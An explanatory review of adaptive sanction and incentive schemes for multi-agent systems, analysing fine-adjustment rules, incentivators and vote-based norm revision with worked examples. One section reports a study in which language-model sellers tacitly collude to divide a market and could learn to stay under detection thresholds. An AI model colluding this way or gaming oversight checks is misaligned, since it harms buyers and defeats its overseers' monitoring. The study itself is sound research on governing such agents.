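# Adaptive sanctions in multi-agent systems whose members cannot all be controlled

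## Norms, sanctions and the objection to adaptive schemes

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, whether programs, people or firms, that act in a shared environment. Often the designer writes the system's rules but does not build its participants. Power markets, file-sharing networks and online marketplaces all admit parties with their own aims. Such a party is an uncontrolled agent, meaning that the designer can influence its decisions but cannot set them. One way to influence uncontrolled agents is an adaptive sanction scheme, a rule or learning process that changes penalties or rewards while the system runs so that these agents follow its norms.

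Several research groups proposed schemes of this kind between 2009 and 2013. In 2016, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues objected in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* that the main centralised proposals require knowledge that nobody has in a system of independent people and organisations. The article also contains a typology of sanctions and a model of the sanctioning process, but the objection is separate from both.

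### Three neighbours and a broker

Nardin and colleagues illustrate their terms with an example from renewable energy trading. John, Joseph and Mary live on the same power network. Each household uses about 1,000 kWh a month and has solar panels that can generate about 400 kWh. A broker buys solar power at $0.05 per kWh from anyone who supplies at least 1,000 kWh in a month, and at $0.02 from anyone who supplies less. Even two households together cannot supply enough for the higher price. When all three plan a holiday for the same month, Joseph suggests that they sell their spare power as a coalition, with each contributing at least 350 kWh.

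Some arithmetic on these prices shows how much depends on each member:

| What the members deliver | Total sold | Price per kWh | Coalition's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three deliver 350 kWh | 1,050 kWh | $0.05 | $52.50 |
| John and Joseph deliver 350 kWh each, Mary nothing | 700 kWh | $0.02 | $14.00 |
| John and Joseph deliver 350 kWh each, Mary 290 kWh | 990 kWh | $0.02 | $19.80 |
| John and Joseph deliver 400 kWh each, Mary 210 kWh | 1,010 kWh | $0.05 | $50.50 |

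A norm is an expectation about an agent's behaviour that the agent is able to violate. In the example, John and Joseph expect Mary to supply the power she agreed to, and all three expect the broker to pay for what it receives. Mary ignores the manufacturer's advice on servicing and her panels break down, so she violates her norm and the coalition gets only the lower price.

A sanction is a negative or positive reaction to an agent breaking or following a norm, meant to promote compliance. John and Joseph might ask Mary for compensation, or warn others that she is unreliable. They might also do nothing, because hardware failures are hard to foresee and Mary has been conscientious in the past. Positive sanctions are equally ordinary. For example, John and Mary thank Joseph for proposing the coalition. These are all peer sanctions, which one participant decides to apply to another. The example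 also includes an institution, a central body that monitors agents and applies sanctions on the system's behalf. Here it is a regulatory agency that can fine the energy provider between 1 and 5% of its monthly profit or bar the broker from new contracts for up to 30 days.

The neighbours, the broker and the grid form a socio-technical system, in which autonomous parties with imperfectly aligned interests interact through technical components. Nardin and colleagues apply the term to the Internet, the global financial system and neighbourhood power cooperatives. Interests diverge even in the cooperative, the smallest of these, where all three neighbours want the higher price but only Mary pays for servicing her panels.

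### Preventing violations or reacting to them

In 1993, Jones and Sergot distinguished two ways to enforce a norm. Regimentation makes violations impossible, while regulation leaves them possible and responds with sanctions. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS* (2013), place the boundary between the two at the edge of the computer system. A bank's software can prevent an account from going into overdraft, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, a program could refuse to register coalition members without solar panels, but it could not make Mary service hers.

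The limit matters most in open systems, which agents can join and leave freely. As Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) point out, the person who specifies the norms of such a system often does not build the agents, and so cannot count on them to obey. Noriega and colleagues add that the agents may be malicious or incompetent, and may represent owners with conflicting goals.

Regimentation can be undesirable even where it is feasible. Centeno, Billhardt and Ossowski, in *Inducing Desirable Behaviour through an Incentives Infrastructure*, give the example of a driver who crosses a solid line to avoid an accident. The coalition faces a similar case in its second year. John's mother has a heart attack, and he brings her home with medical equipment that uses a lot of power. A device that locked in his promised 350 kWh would have protected the norm to his mother's detriment. Instead, John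 asks a friend, George, to take his place, and the coalition still reaches 1,000 kWh.

### Why a fixed penalty can miss

Designers usually choose the size of a penalty before they know which agents will join the system. Centeno and colleagues point out that designers then have to assume both that the agents care about a particular thing, usually money, and how large a change in it will deter them. Traffic fines rest on both assumptions, since most drivers pay the same amount for the same offence, however much that amount matters to them.

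Either assumption can fail in the coalition. Suppose that servicing costs Mary $30, that her panels will certainly fail without it, and that members share the income according to what they deliver. A breakdown then costs her $17.50 in lost income plus any fine. With a $10 fine she loses $27.50, so she is better off skipping the servicing. A fine above $12.50 would make servicing the better choice. If servicing costs $60, however, the fine has to exceed $42.50, and the person who sets it does not know which price Mary faces, or whether she cares more about losing money than about losing an afternoon or her neighbours' good opinion.

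Setting the fine high to be safe can also keep careful owners from joining. A member who delivers 350 kWh earns $17.50 in the coalition and $7 alone, so joining is worth $10.50 a month. A careful owner who still expects an accidental shortfall one month in four would pay an average of about $10.60 a month in fines, at $42.50 each, and so would stay out. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework* (2009), design their scheme around this problem in business contracts. They assume that the institution does not know how much risk its agents will tolerate or how far they will honour a commitment that is no longer profitable. High fines discourage cautious agents from signing contracts, and if the institution demands deposits to secure the fines, some agents will be unable to afford them.

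Simulations comparing fixed and adaptive penalties have had mixed results. Centeno and Billhardt (2011), in *Adaptive Regulation of Open MAS*, simulated 50 computers sharing a file under three fixed norms, with a higher connection fee for violators and perfect detection. They deliberately chose a population that cared about the fee. Under both the fixed norms and the adaptive mechanism, 49 of the 50 computers obtained the whole file, but downloads took longer with the adaptive mechanism because it had to learn. With a population less sensitive to the fee, they report that the adaptive mechanism clearly did better, though they give no figures. An earlier test by Centeno and colleagues, with 30 agents moving on a grid, included a population that gave money only a tenth of the weight in its decisions. For that population, the adaptive mechanism served the system's goal only slightly better than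 the fixed fine did. A fixed penalty can therefore work well when the designer has guessed the population correctly, and the case for adapting depends on how often the guess is wrong and how much harm a wrong guess does.

The regulatory agency's fine of 1 to 5% of profit varies with the circumstances of each case, but it is not adaptive in this sense because the range is fixed. Under an adaptive scheme, the agency would observe how the market behaved over some period and then change the range, or switch from fines to suspensions, for the next period.

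### The objection of 2016

Nardin and colleagues aimed their objection at the work of three groups. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, in papers of 2009 and 2011, had an institution raise or lower fines according to the number of violations. Centeno, Billhardt and their co-authors, in papers of 2011 and 2013, gave each agent a software intermediary that adjusts the consequences of its actions. In *Using Incentive Mechanisms for an Adaptive Regulation of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Centeno and Billhardt (2011) stated their aim as improving the global utility of a system whose design proves inadequate or whose population changes. Campos, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2012), in *Robust regulation adaptation in multi-agent systems*, adapted a system's regulations by case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adjusting the solution to a similar old one.

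Nardin and colleagues write that all these mechanisms "require a priori knowledge" of the global utility function and of whether the system's utility is rising or falling. They conclude that the need for a global utility function "renders these approaches non-viable for STSs" (socio-technical systems).

A global utility function gives every state of the whole system one number for how good it is. Centeno and colleagues write one as a weighted sum,

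U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where x is a state of the system, each u scores one attribute of that state, and each w is the weight of that attribute. In a system that consisted only of the three neighbours, monthly income might serve as the whole function. The wider market is harder. At one point in the example a factory offers to pay extra for power, and the broker diverts to it the supply it had promised to the neighbours. The factory gains and the neighbours lose. Whether the system as a whole has gained depends on the weights, and somebody has to choose them.

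The objection from Nardin and colleagues therefore combines two claims, that these schemes need the global utility function and that they need information about whether the system is gaining or losing. The first claim is stronger. Anyone who has the function and can observe the state of the system can work out whether it is gaining, but it is also possible to tell without the function. Joseph, for example, can see from the broker's payments that July went worse than June without having a formula for the value of a month.

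Their verdict of non-viability rests on the utility function alone. They offer no separate argument for it, although their definition of a socio-technical system suggests one, since parties whose interests diverge may never agree on a single number. "A priori" is also a puzzling term for gains and losses, because nobody can know before a system starts whether it will be gaining next month. The claim makes most sense if it means that the scheme's operator must have a reliable signal of gain or loss from the outset, rather than having to discover one along the way.

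The objection also probably does not fit all three targets equally well. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira adjust fines with a formula that contains the numbers of violations and agents but no explicit utility function. Nardin and colleagues say that the mechanism of Campos and colleagues modifies penalties for violations, whereas Campos and colleagues say that it copes with violators without any specific mechanism for enforcing compliance. Whether the objection succeeds against a scheme depends on what information the scheme uses.

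### Five kinds of information

The least demanding kind is a count of violations and a violation target, which is the share of violations that a scheme accepts before it raises a sanction. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira set their target at 10% in their experiments. For the coalition, the count is the number of times a member delivers less than 350 kWh. A meter on each roof would supply it, if the meters are accurate. But a count is a poor guide to harm. Mary's deliveries of 290 kWh and 210 kWh each count as one violation. In the table, the smaller shortfall costs the coalition the higher price, but the larger one does not, because in that month John and Joseph delivered more than they had promised.

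A performance reading is an observation of how well the system is doing now, made without knowledge of the function that produces it. The broker's monthly payment is such a reading. If it drops from $52.50 to $14, the members know that something went wrong, even if they have forgotten the terms of the contract, but they don't know who caused the drop. The reading also covers only what the broker pays for. In the year of John's emergency, the coalition received its full price, and the members could not tell from the payment what had happened in his family.

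An institution that has the global utility function itself can score states that have never occurred. The coalition's income, for example, is $0.05 per kWh sold if sales reach 1,000 kWh and $0.02 per kWh if they do not. From this function, the institution can tell in advance that the last few kilowatt-hours before the threshold are worth far more than any others, which it could not learn from a single month's payment.

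To use the function to choose which behaviour to encourage, an institution also needs a model of each action's effects. For example, it has to estimate how much more power Mary's panels will produce if she has them serviced in June. The effect on income also depends on the other members. If John and Joseph both deliver 350 kWh, Mary's 350 kWh adds $38.50 to the coalition's income; if only one of them delivers, it adds $7. Centeno and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation of each action's result has to be written separately for each domain, and their 2010 version leaves out conflicts with other agents' simultaneous actions. In the coalition, that omission would hide most of the value of Mary's contribution.

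The remaining kind is knowledge of the agents' preferences, which determine how they respond to a sanction. A fine may persuade Mary if she cares about money, and a warning to the neighbours may if she cares about her reputation. Probably neither would have kept John on holiday when his mother fell ill. An institution can ask agents what they want, or infer it from how they react to successive incentives, as Centeno and colleagues do.

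A scheme may combine several of these kinds and omit the others. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, start with some knowledge of the agents' preferences and learn from monitored data how obeying a norm relates to achieving the system's objectives. For the coalition, that would mean recording each month whether every member had delivered 350 kWh and whether the broker had paid the higher price, then using that record and the members' known preferences to revise the fine.

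## Fines that follow the rate of violations

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira designed their violation-counting institution for electronic business contracts, in which software agents sign and carry out agreements for companies. They argue that the parties usually specify consequences only for the most likely breaches, because foreseeing everything is costly or impossible. Self-interested agents can then profit from the gaps. The institution starts without information about where these gaps are, but it can detect which obligations agents often break.

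In the economics of law enforcement, the fine should equal the harm done if every violator pays and the parties are indifferent to risk. If the parties dislike risk, the best fine tends to be lower, because the chance of an accidental violation already discourages them. An institution would therefore need to know how its agents feel about risk to calculate the right fine. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira instead let the institution search for the fine by counting violations.

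### One fine for each obligation

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $100, after which a seller will deliver some goods. If the seller fails to deliver, it must return the money with 10% added. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira represent a contract like this as a commitment tree. Each point in the tree is an obligation, with one branch for what follows if the agent fulfils it and another for if the agent violates it. The tree for this contract shows that nothing follows if the buyer never pays, or if the seller neither delivers nor returns the $110.

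The institution attaches a fine to every obligation in the tree, including those for which the contract has no remedy. All fines start at zero, and the institution adds them to whatever the contract prescribes. The $110 compensates the buyer, while the fine is meant only to deter. Since the institution changes only the fines, it needs no information about what the contract covers. The adaptive institution of Campos and colleagues, by contrast, needs a domain-specific function that specifies how to change a norm when the system misses a goal.

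A single violation does not justify raising a fine. A seller that cannot keep two contracts may break the less important one and accept the agreed remedy. If many sellers break the same obligation, however, they are probably exploiting a flaw in the contract.

### Agents with unknown attitudes

Two numbers describe each agent in the model. Risk tolerance, R, determines whether the agent signs a contract, and social awareness, S, determines whether it keeps its commitments when violating them would pay better. Both lie between 0 and 1. With the settings that Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira used, an agent signs if

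highest fine it could face ≤ 10·R/(1 − R),

and fulfils an obligation if

advantage of violating it ≤ 10·S/(1 − S).

An agent with R = 0.5 accepts fines of up to 10, while an agent with R = 0.1 accepts them only up to 1.1. An agent with S = 0.5 gives up an advantage of as much as 10 to keep its word, and an agent with S = 0 gives up nothing.

A higher fine therefore makes violation less attractive but reduces the number of agents who sign. For example, an obligation might cost 10 to fulfil and have no further consequences, in a population whose values of R and S are spread evenly. Without a fine, half of the agents who face the obligation violate it. A fine of 5 reduces this to a third, but a third of the population then refuses to sign a contract that includes the obligation. At a fine of 8, a sixth violate it and four in nine refuse to sign.

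The institution observes neither R nor S, but it does need to know one thing about agents' preferences, which is that they would rather not pay fines. *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting* (Lopes Cardoso, 2010) states this explicitly.

### When a fine rises and when it falls

After each step of the simulation, the institution compares the number of violations of each obligation with a tolerated number:

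tolerated violations = 2·Th·N/(1 + e^(−5x/N)) − Th·N,

where N is the number of agents in the system, x is the number who had to decide about this obligation in the step, and Th is the violation target. If violations exceed the tolerated number, the fine for that obligation rises by 0.1. Otherwise it falls by 0.01. The institution charges the fine rounded to one decimal place, so ten quiet steps lower the amount that agents actually pay by 0.1.

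For 1,000 agents and a target of 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| Agents who faced the obligation (x) | Tolerated violations | As a share of x |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 24.5 | 24% |
| 500 | 84.8 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 98.7 | 10% |

The curve lets the institution set different fines for the same number of violations. Ten violations among ten agents lead to a higher fine than ten among a hundred. A fixed limit of 100 violations would have missed the high rate in the smaller group.

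The table also shows that an institution with a target of 0.1 accepts violations by about 25% of those who face an obligation when few agents face it, and by 10% only when nearly everyone does. A designer who wanted no more than one broken delivery in ten among a small group would have to set the target at about 0.04.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 agents face the obligation from the earlier example in every step. At a fine of 8.0, about 83 of them violate it, which is below the tolerated 84.8, so the fine starts to fall. When it reaches 7.9, about 87 violate it and the fine goes back up. One increase cancels ten decreases, so a fine above zero can hold its level only if violations exceed the tolerated number in about one step in eleven. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira describe the resulting fines as the lowest that keep violations below the tolerated number, but the fines do this in only about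 ten steps out of eleven. Violations regularly exceed the tolerated number because the fine is repeatedly lowered to test whether a smaller one would be enough.

### What settled in the simulations

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira ran the rule with 10,000 agents for 1,000 steps, with a target of 0.1. Fulfilling an obligation cost an agent 10 and gave the other party 12. The simulation drew R and S evenly across their range. The agents' strategies ranged from comparing the cost of one obligation with its fine to working through every path in the tree. Fines levelled off in all five published combinations of tree and strategy.

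In the simplest of these contracts, one party performs first and the other performs in return. The agents considered only the next obligation. The first party had a reason to perform, since it spent 10 and expected 12. The second party had already received its benefit and had only a cost left, so it often failed to perform. The institution raised the fine for violating the second obligation and left the fine for the first at zero. Violations of the second obligation then fell to the tolerated number.

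In another contract, a party that broke its main obligation owed a fallback duty. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira tested this contract with agents that examined the whole tree and assumed their partners would do the same. At first these agents broke the first obligation, because they expected the partner to break both its own obligation and its fallback duty. Once the fines on the fallback duties were high enough, agents started to keep the main obligations. Violations of the main obligations stopped before step 400, and the fines on them fell to zero. The institution updated each fine separately, without information about how the obligations depended on one another.

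High fines reduced the number of contracts in the two combinations where agents examined the whole tree. Restraining these agents required higher fines, and cautious agents avoided contracts. In the other three combinations, Lopes Cardoso found that high fines had only a marginal effect on contracting.

Lopes Cardoso also varied the population, using the contract with fallback duties. When he lowered typical risk tolerance from 0.4 to 0.1, the highest fines fell because fewer agents would sign under them, and the fines on the main obligations rose to partly offset the lost deterrence. Populations with less social awareness received higher fines. *Social control in a normative framework* (Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, 2011) likewise reports that the institution imposes lower sanctions on risk-averse or socially concerned populations. These results fit the aim of imposing no heavier sanctions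 than a population requires.

The rule failed in a population where R and S both clustered around 0.1. Few agents signed, and those who did broke their commitments. Under the formulas, an agent with R = 0.1 signs only if no fine is above 1.1, but an agent with S = 0.1 spends 10 on an obligation only if it faces at least about 8.9 in total fines. A party to this contract could incur two fines, one for its main obligation and one for its fallback duty, but two fines of 1.1 total only 2.2. No method of setting fines could have solved this problem, with or without a utility function. Solving it would have required a different kind of sanction or a better contract.

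### What the rule takes for granted

The model rests on four assumptions:

- The institution detects every violation.
- Monitoring and punishment cost it nothing.
- Agents cannot escape a fine, for example because they left a deposit with the institution when they joined.
- The population stays the same throughout a run.

The first assumption matters most to a rule based on counting, because hidden violations lower the count and so lower the fine. The assumption is plausible for payments that pass through the institution's own accounts, but less so for the quality of a delivery, which the buyer and seller may dispute.

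On the fourth assumption, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira expect that the institution would adapt quickly to a changing population, since it lowers fines whenever it can. The step sizes suggest that it would adapt quickly only when raising fines. If a careless group joined, a fine could rise from 0 to 8 in 80 steps. If a conscientious group then replaced it, the fine would take 800 steps to come back down, which is most of an experiment. In the meantime, the newcomers would face a fine suited to their predecessors, and the cautious ones might not sign at all.

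The experiments also simplified each contract by having the simulation play the partner. The partner always fulfilled its obligations, although agents could imagine one who would cheat them. The results therefore show that fines can settle around a population's behaviour when agents respond to the fines, but not whether they would settle if agents also responded to each other.

### Whether the rule needs a utility function

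The 2016 objection is based on an inaccurate description of this rule. The institution never scores the system's state, so it needs no global utility function, and nothing in the formula indicates whether the system is gaining or losing. The tolerated-violations formula only separates an acceptable number of violations from an excessive one, though Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira call it a "goal function", which may have encouraged the misreading.

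de Lima, Nardin and Sichman, in *Gavel*, make a different criticism, and one that fits better. They write that the mechanism applies pre-defined sanctions without regard to individual or contextual information. The size of the fine is not pre-defined, since it follows the count. But the institution can only fine, and everyone who breaks a given obligation in the same step pays the same amount, whether it was a first lapse or a habit. In the solar coalition, Mary would pay the same for skipping the servicing as John would for bringing home his sick mother.

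A defender of the objection can reply that the target rests on an unstated judgement about what is good for the system. Someone has to decide that one violation in ten is acceptable and one in five is not. A lower target means fewer broken contracts, but also higher fines and fewer contracts signed, so whoever chooses the target decides how much trade to give up for greater trust. Applying one target to every obligation is a further judgement, because it tolerates late deliveries of medicine as often as late deliveries of desks.

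This reply is sound, but much of the original claim still holds. People can agree on a target without agreeing on how good every state of the system is. A buyer may want few broken deliveries because she needs the goods, and a seller may want the same because he needs customers to trust the market. Neither has to state how much the other's interests count. A target is also easy to publish, dispute and change, whereas a utility function for a whole market would have to weigh everyone's interests.

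A more serious difficulty is that the number of violations does not show whether the norm is worth keeping. One contract in the experiments obliges the first party to perform, the second to perform in return, and the first to perform again. If both comply, the first spends 20 and receives 12, a loss of 8, while the second gains 14. Some agents noticed that they did better by breaking the first obligation and fulfilling the fallback duty instead, which left each side with a gain of 2 before any fine. The institution responded by raising the fine on the first obligation. Agents then began to break the last obligation, and the institution raised that fine too.

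Whether the institution was right to enforce the contract with fines depends on how one compares the parties. Full compliance produces a total gain of 6, while the agents' way of avoiding it produces 4. Someone who cares only about the total would support the fines, but someone who objects to enforcing a contract that leaves one side worse off would not. The institution enforces the contract in either case, so whoever wrote the norms is left to decide whose gain matters more.

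The same rule would work for a cartel. If sellers agreed to limit their output to keep prices high, and appointed an institution to count breaches of the limit, the institution would raise the fine until most sellers complied. Buyers would be worse off as compliance rose. An institution meant to prevent cartels needs information other than the rate of violations to recognise one.

### Published penalties for language-model sellers

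*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) builds an institution of this second type and tests it on sellers run by large language models. The sellers were two firms competing in a repeated Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm could make one of two products for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. The firms could not talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits.

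Firms in such a market can collude without an agreement if each gradually leaves one product to the other. The market design, copied from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, has a price of $100 when nothing is on sale. That figure and the two costs imply that independent competition leads to a price of about $63 for each product. If each firm monopolizes the product it can supply at lower cost, the price is $70 and profits are about a quarter higher. By the usual economic measure, buyers lose $1.25 for every extra dollar the sellers earn.

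The institution uses a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and finally suspended. A detection program that uses no language model checks for four patterns: simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar output over several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A second program then applies the sanctions in the file. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A firm earns a credit after two rounds of recovery and can use it to lower its fine by one level.

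Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this institution with a market without any rules on collusion, and with one in which each seller's prompt contained a written ban on it. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model and three mixed pairs. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the level expected under independent competition:

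| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The governance graph lowered the mean grade in all six pairings. The ban had no reliable effect, and the grade in the markets with two copies of GPT-5 Mini was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

The differences are large, but the grades are based on two of the patterns that the institution punishes. Firms that learned to avoid those patterns would receive a better grade even if buyers gained little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits also fell, from about $79,800 per run without rules to $66,800 under the governance graph, but part of that drop is the fines themselves. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines, because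 firms under the governance graph received a notice every round with their current standing and advice to diversify, while those under the ban read the same fixed text throughout.

The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. One GPT-5 Mini seller had paid $3,028 by round 25 and was still subject to the 100% rate, with no clean rounds. The file contains no higher fine for such a firm. The only further sanction is suspension, which leaves buyers with one seller in a two-firm market. The institution suspended firms 12 times and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

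To detect collusion, the institution has to observe how much of each product every firm makes in every round. These figures are public in the simulation, but many real firms keep theirs private. The designers also needed a model of the market to set the thresholds, which they based on how the market would look under competition and under monopoly, then refined in pilot runs. This approach requires much more information than the count that Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira use. It still doesn't require a global utility function, though the designers had already decided that the buyers' loss mattered more than the sellers' gain.

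Each firm's sanctions depend on its conduct, and a firm that reoffends moves up a ladder of penalties. But the scheme is not adaptive in the sense used here, because the ladder's steps, rates and thresholds stay fixed for the whole run. The designers tried several versions of the institution beforehand, kept one that reduced severe collusion, and collected the reported results only after fixing that version. If sellers found a way to divide the market below the thresholds, the institution could not respond until somebody wrote a new file. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's rule could raise the rates when detected violations became frequent, but it would not help with this problem, since it would not count collusion below the thresholds.

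## Incentives and rules tuned to a stated system goal

An institution that only counts violations will enforce a harmful norm as firmly as a useful one. Three research groups avoided this problem by giving the institution a goal for the whole system, such as spreading a file quickly or keeping traffic moving. One group adjusts the incentives that each agent faces, another changes what the norms permit, and the third changes the fines for breaking them. All three designs require somebody to state the goal first, but they differ in what other information they need.

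### An intermediary for every agent

Centeno and colleagues assign each agent a software intermediary called an incentivator. The agent's actions pass through the incentivator, which can attach consequences to them. For example, it could lower a computer's connection fee if the computer uploads part of a file. The agent can check beforehand which incentives apply to which actions.

The incentivator first decides which action to encourage. A simulator predicts the state that each available action would lead to. The incentivator scores these states with the global utility function and ranks the actions accordingly. The expected behaviour is whichever action scores highest at that moment, rather than one prescribed by a written norm.

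The utility function is a weighted sum, which is valid only if each attribute's value does not depend on the others. The solar coalition would fail this condition if the attributes were the three households' deliveries, because the value of Mary's power depends on what her neighbours deliver. The designer could instead use the coalition's total income as a single attribute. But the simulator would then have to predict what John and Joseph will deliver, and the 2010 version assumes that agents do not influence one another's actions or utility.

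### Finding out what an agent responds to

The incentivator learns its agent's preferences through a simple form of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running score for each option. First it picks an attribute to change, such as the fee, and then it picks a new value for that attribute. If the agent performs the encouraged action, the reward R is +1. Otherwise it is −1. The incentivator then updates the score Q of the option it tried:

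new Q = Q + α(R − Q),

where α determines how quickly new results outweigh old ones. With α = 0.1 and a starting score of 0, three successes raise the score to 0.27, and a failure then lowers it to 0.14. An incentive that works three times in four ends up with a score of around 0.5. The incentivator usually chooses the option with the highest score, but occasionally it tries one at random, in case the agent cares more about something else.

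A reward of +1 does not show that the incentive caused the action, since the agent may have wanted to do it anyway. Centeno and colleagues acknowledge this and expect continued experimentation to correct for it. That is plausible for the ranking of attributes. If an agent would upload half the time regardless, the scores of all attributes rise, and the one that matters to the agent should still score highest. But the institution may reward many uploads that it would have got without an incentive.

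Before it offers an incentive for an action, the incentivator checks that the action would still be worth more to the system than the next-best action without an incentive. Suppose an agent has three possible actions, worth 10, 8 and 3 to the system. If the incentive reduces an action's value to the system by 1, the best action is worth 9, which is more than 8, so the incentivator encourages it. If the incentive reduces the value by 4, the best action is worth only 6, so the incentivator moves to the second action. That action is worth 4 with the incentive, which is more than the 3 from the last action, so it passes the check.

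In this example, the system gets 4 when it could have had 6 by paying for the best action. The check goes wrong because it compares each action with the next one on the list rather than with what the agent would do without an incentive.

### Thirty agents on a grid

Centeno and colleagues tested the incentivators with 30 agents that started at the centre of a coloured grid 200 squares wide and moved around it for 100 steps. The system's utility depended on how close the agents stayed to the centre and how much money the system held. The agents' goals were to reach a corner, stand on a preferred colour and save money. Each move cost an agent one unit, which went to the system. The incentivators could repaint squares and raise or lower an agent's money by up to 5%. For comparison, a second version of the system imposed a fixed fine of 50 on agents that went more than 10 squares from the centre.

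The first test used random weights in the utility functions. Both the system and the agents did better with incentivators than with the fine, although Centeno and colleagues published these results only as curves. Under the fine, the agents' average utility began to fall at about step 10, when some agents reached the boundary and chose to cross it and pay. The average rose again as they got closer to their corners. In the second test, the agents cared little about money, and the system did only slightly better with incentivators than with the fine.

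Some of the incentivators' advantage in the first test may have come from their ability to change colours as well as money. The fixed norm could only take money, so the test does not separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having a second kind of incentive. Repainting a square for one agent also changes it for any other agent there, which makes it hard to treat the agents as independent.

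Another problem is that the utility function counts the system's money as a benefit, and fines add to that money. An agent that leaves the centre lowers the system's utility by moving away but raises it by paying the fine. If the weight on money is high enough, violating the norm increases the system's utility overall.

### Incentivators that learn together

In their 2011 file-sharing experiment, Centeno and Billhardt dropped the assumption of independence. The incentivators exchange information through a gossip algorithm, in which each program passes its information to others until it spreads through the network. They use this information to calculate a global reward, from which they learn which combination of actions to encourage. The system's utility was higher when computers transferred more blocks of the file, used less of the network and finished sooner. If the reward reflects this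 utility, the incentivators no longer need a simulator to predict an action's effects, but they still need the utility function.

The incentivators could change each computer's bandwidth and connection fee. Under the competing fixed norms, a computer could not use more than 85% of its bandwidth or request a block from more than 85% of its neighbours, and it had to upload a block when at least 25% of its bandwidth was free. Breaking a norm raised the fee by 5 units.

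When Centeno and Billhardt combined the norms with the incentives, all 50 computers obtained the whole file, one more than under either mechanism alone. This took only slightly longer than with the norms alone, and the system's utility was at its highest. Adaptive incentives may therefore work best as a supplement to sensible norms, at least in a population that responds to the fee, as this one did.

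The computers' own utility was highest without any regulation and second highest with incentives alone. Centeno and Billhardt attribute the second result to the fee reductions that the incentivators could offer. These reductions did not lower the system's utility in the experiment, because its utility function did not include income from fees. An operator who paid for the network out of those fees would need a different function, and might find that the incentives were no longer worth their cost.

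### Limits set by vote

Campos and colleagues also study file sharing, but their institution changes the norms rather than the incentives. Agents at the lower level of their architecture share the data, while assistants at the upper level each observe a group of agents and propose changes to the norms. The experiments had 12 computers and three assistants, and the goal was to get the data to every computer as quickly as possible. One norm limited how much of its bandwidth a computer could use, and the other limited how many computers it could send data to at once. Sending too much at once can saturate the network and sending too little leaves capacity unused, so the best limits change as the data spreads.

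The assistants revise the limits every 50 time steps by case-based reasoning:

1. Each assistant describes the current situation with seven numbers, such as the share of computers that already have the data and the share still waiting for it.
2. It retrieves the most similar situations from its records and averages the limits that applied in them, giving more weight to limits that worked well.
3. The assistants vote on the new limits. The most common proposal wins, and a tie leaves the limits as they are. An assistant may cast a blank vote if nobody in its own group is waiting for data but computers in other groups are.
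4. After another 50 steps, each assistant scores the result and uses the score to update its records.

For example, an assistant might find two similar situations. In one, computers could send to five others at once, and the result scored 0.8. In the other, they could send to two, and the result scored 0.4. The average limit, weighted by score, is (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4)/1.2 = 4, so the assistant votes for a limit of four.

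The total time is known only at the end, when it is too late to change the limits. The assistants therefore use a substitute score:

score = (actual progress − worst possible progress)/(best possible progress − worst possible progress).

Progress means the increase in the share of computers that have the data. If that share could have risen by between 0 and 20 percentage points and actually rose by 12, the score is 0.6. An assistant starts with no records, so it first follows a rule the designer wrote. It soon stops needing this rule, which supplied only 1.3% of the roughly 170 cases an assistant had on average.

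Campos and colleagues compared this system with a simplified version of BitTorrent, a common file-sharing protocol, and with a system that had assistants but fixed limits:

| | Time to reach every computer | Network cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified BitTorrent | 986 | 206,592 |
| Assistants with fixed limits | 793 | 338,448 |
| Assistants with adaptive limits | 733 | 348,400 |

The adaptive system was about a quarter faster than BitTorrent, saving 254 time steps. Adapting the limits saved 61 of these. The other 193 came from the assistants' other work, which included telling computers which sources to contact.

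The adaptive system also put 69% more load on the network than BitTorrent, mainly because computers downloaded some data from several sources to compare their speeds. Campos and colleagues expect this extra load to fall when the data comes in several pieces. The goal in the experiment covered only time, so the assistants had no reason to reduce the load.

### Coping with violators without punishing them

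The assistants change only the limits, so Nardin and colleagues are wrong to say that the mechanism modifies penalties. The confusion may have arisen because Campos and colleagues say they follow the approach of a 2009 system by Bou, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, which modified penalties as agents' behaviour changed. Campos and colleagues argue that enforcing norms and monitoring compliance both use resources, which an institution can save by measuring performance instead.

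To test the system against violators, Campos and colleagues made 30%, 70% or all of the computers exceed the limits by 30%, 70% or 100%. A computer exceeding a limit of three recipients by 100%, for example, would try to send to six. Violations slowed the sharing by at most 16% with adaptive limits and 24% with fixed ones. However, performance improved again when every computer violated the norms. Campos and colleagues attribute this partly to the network already being saturated and partly to the assistants handling some situations better than others.

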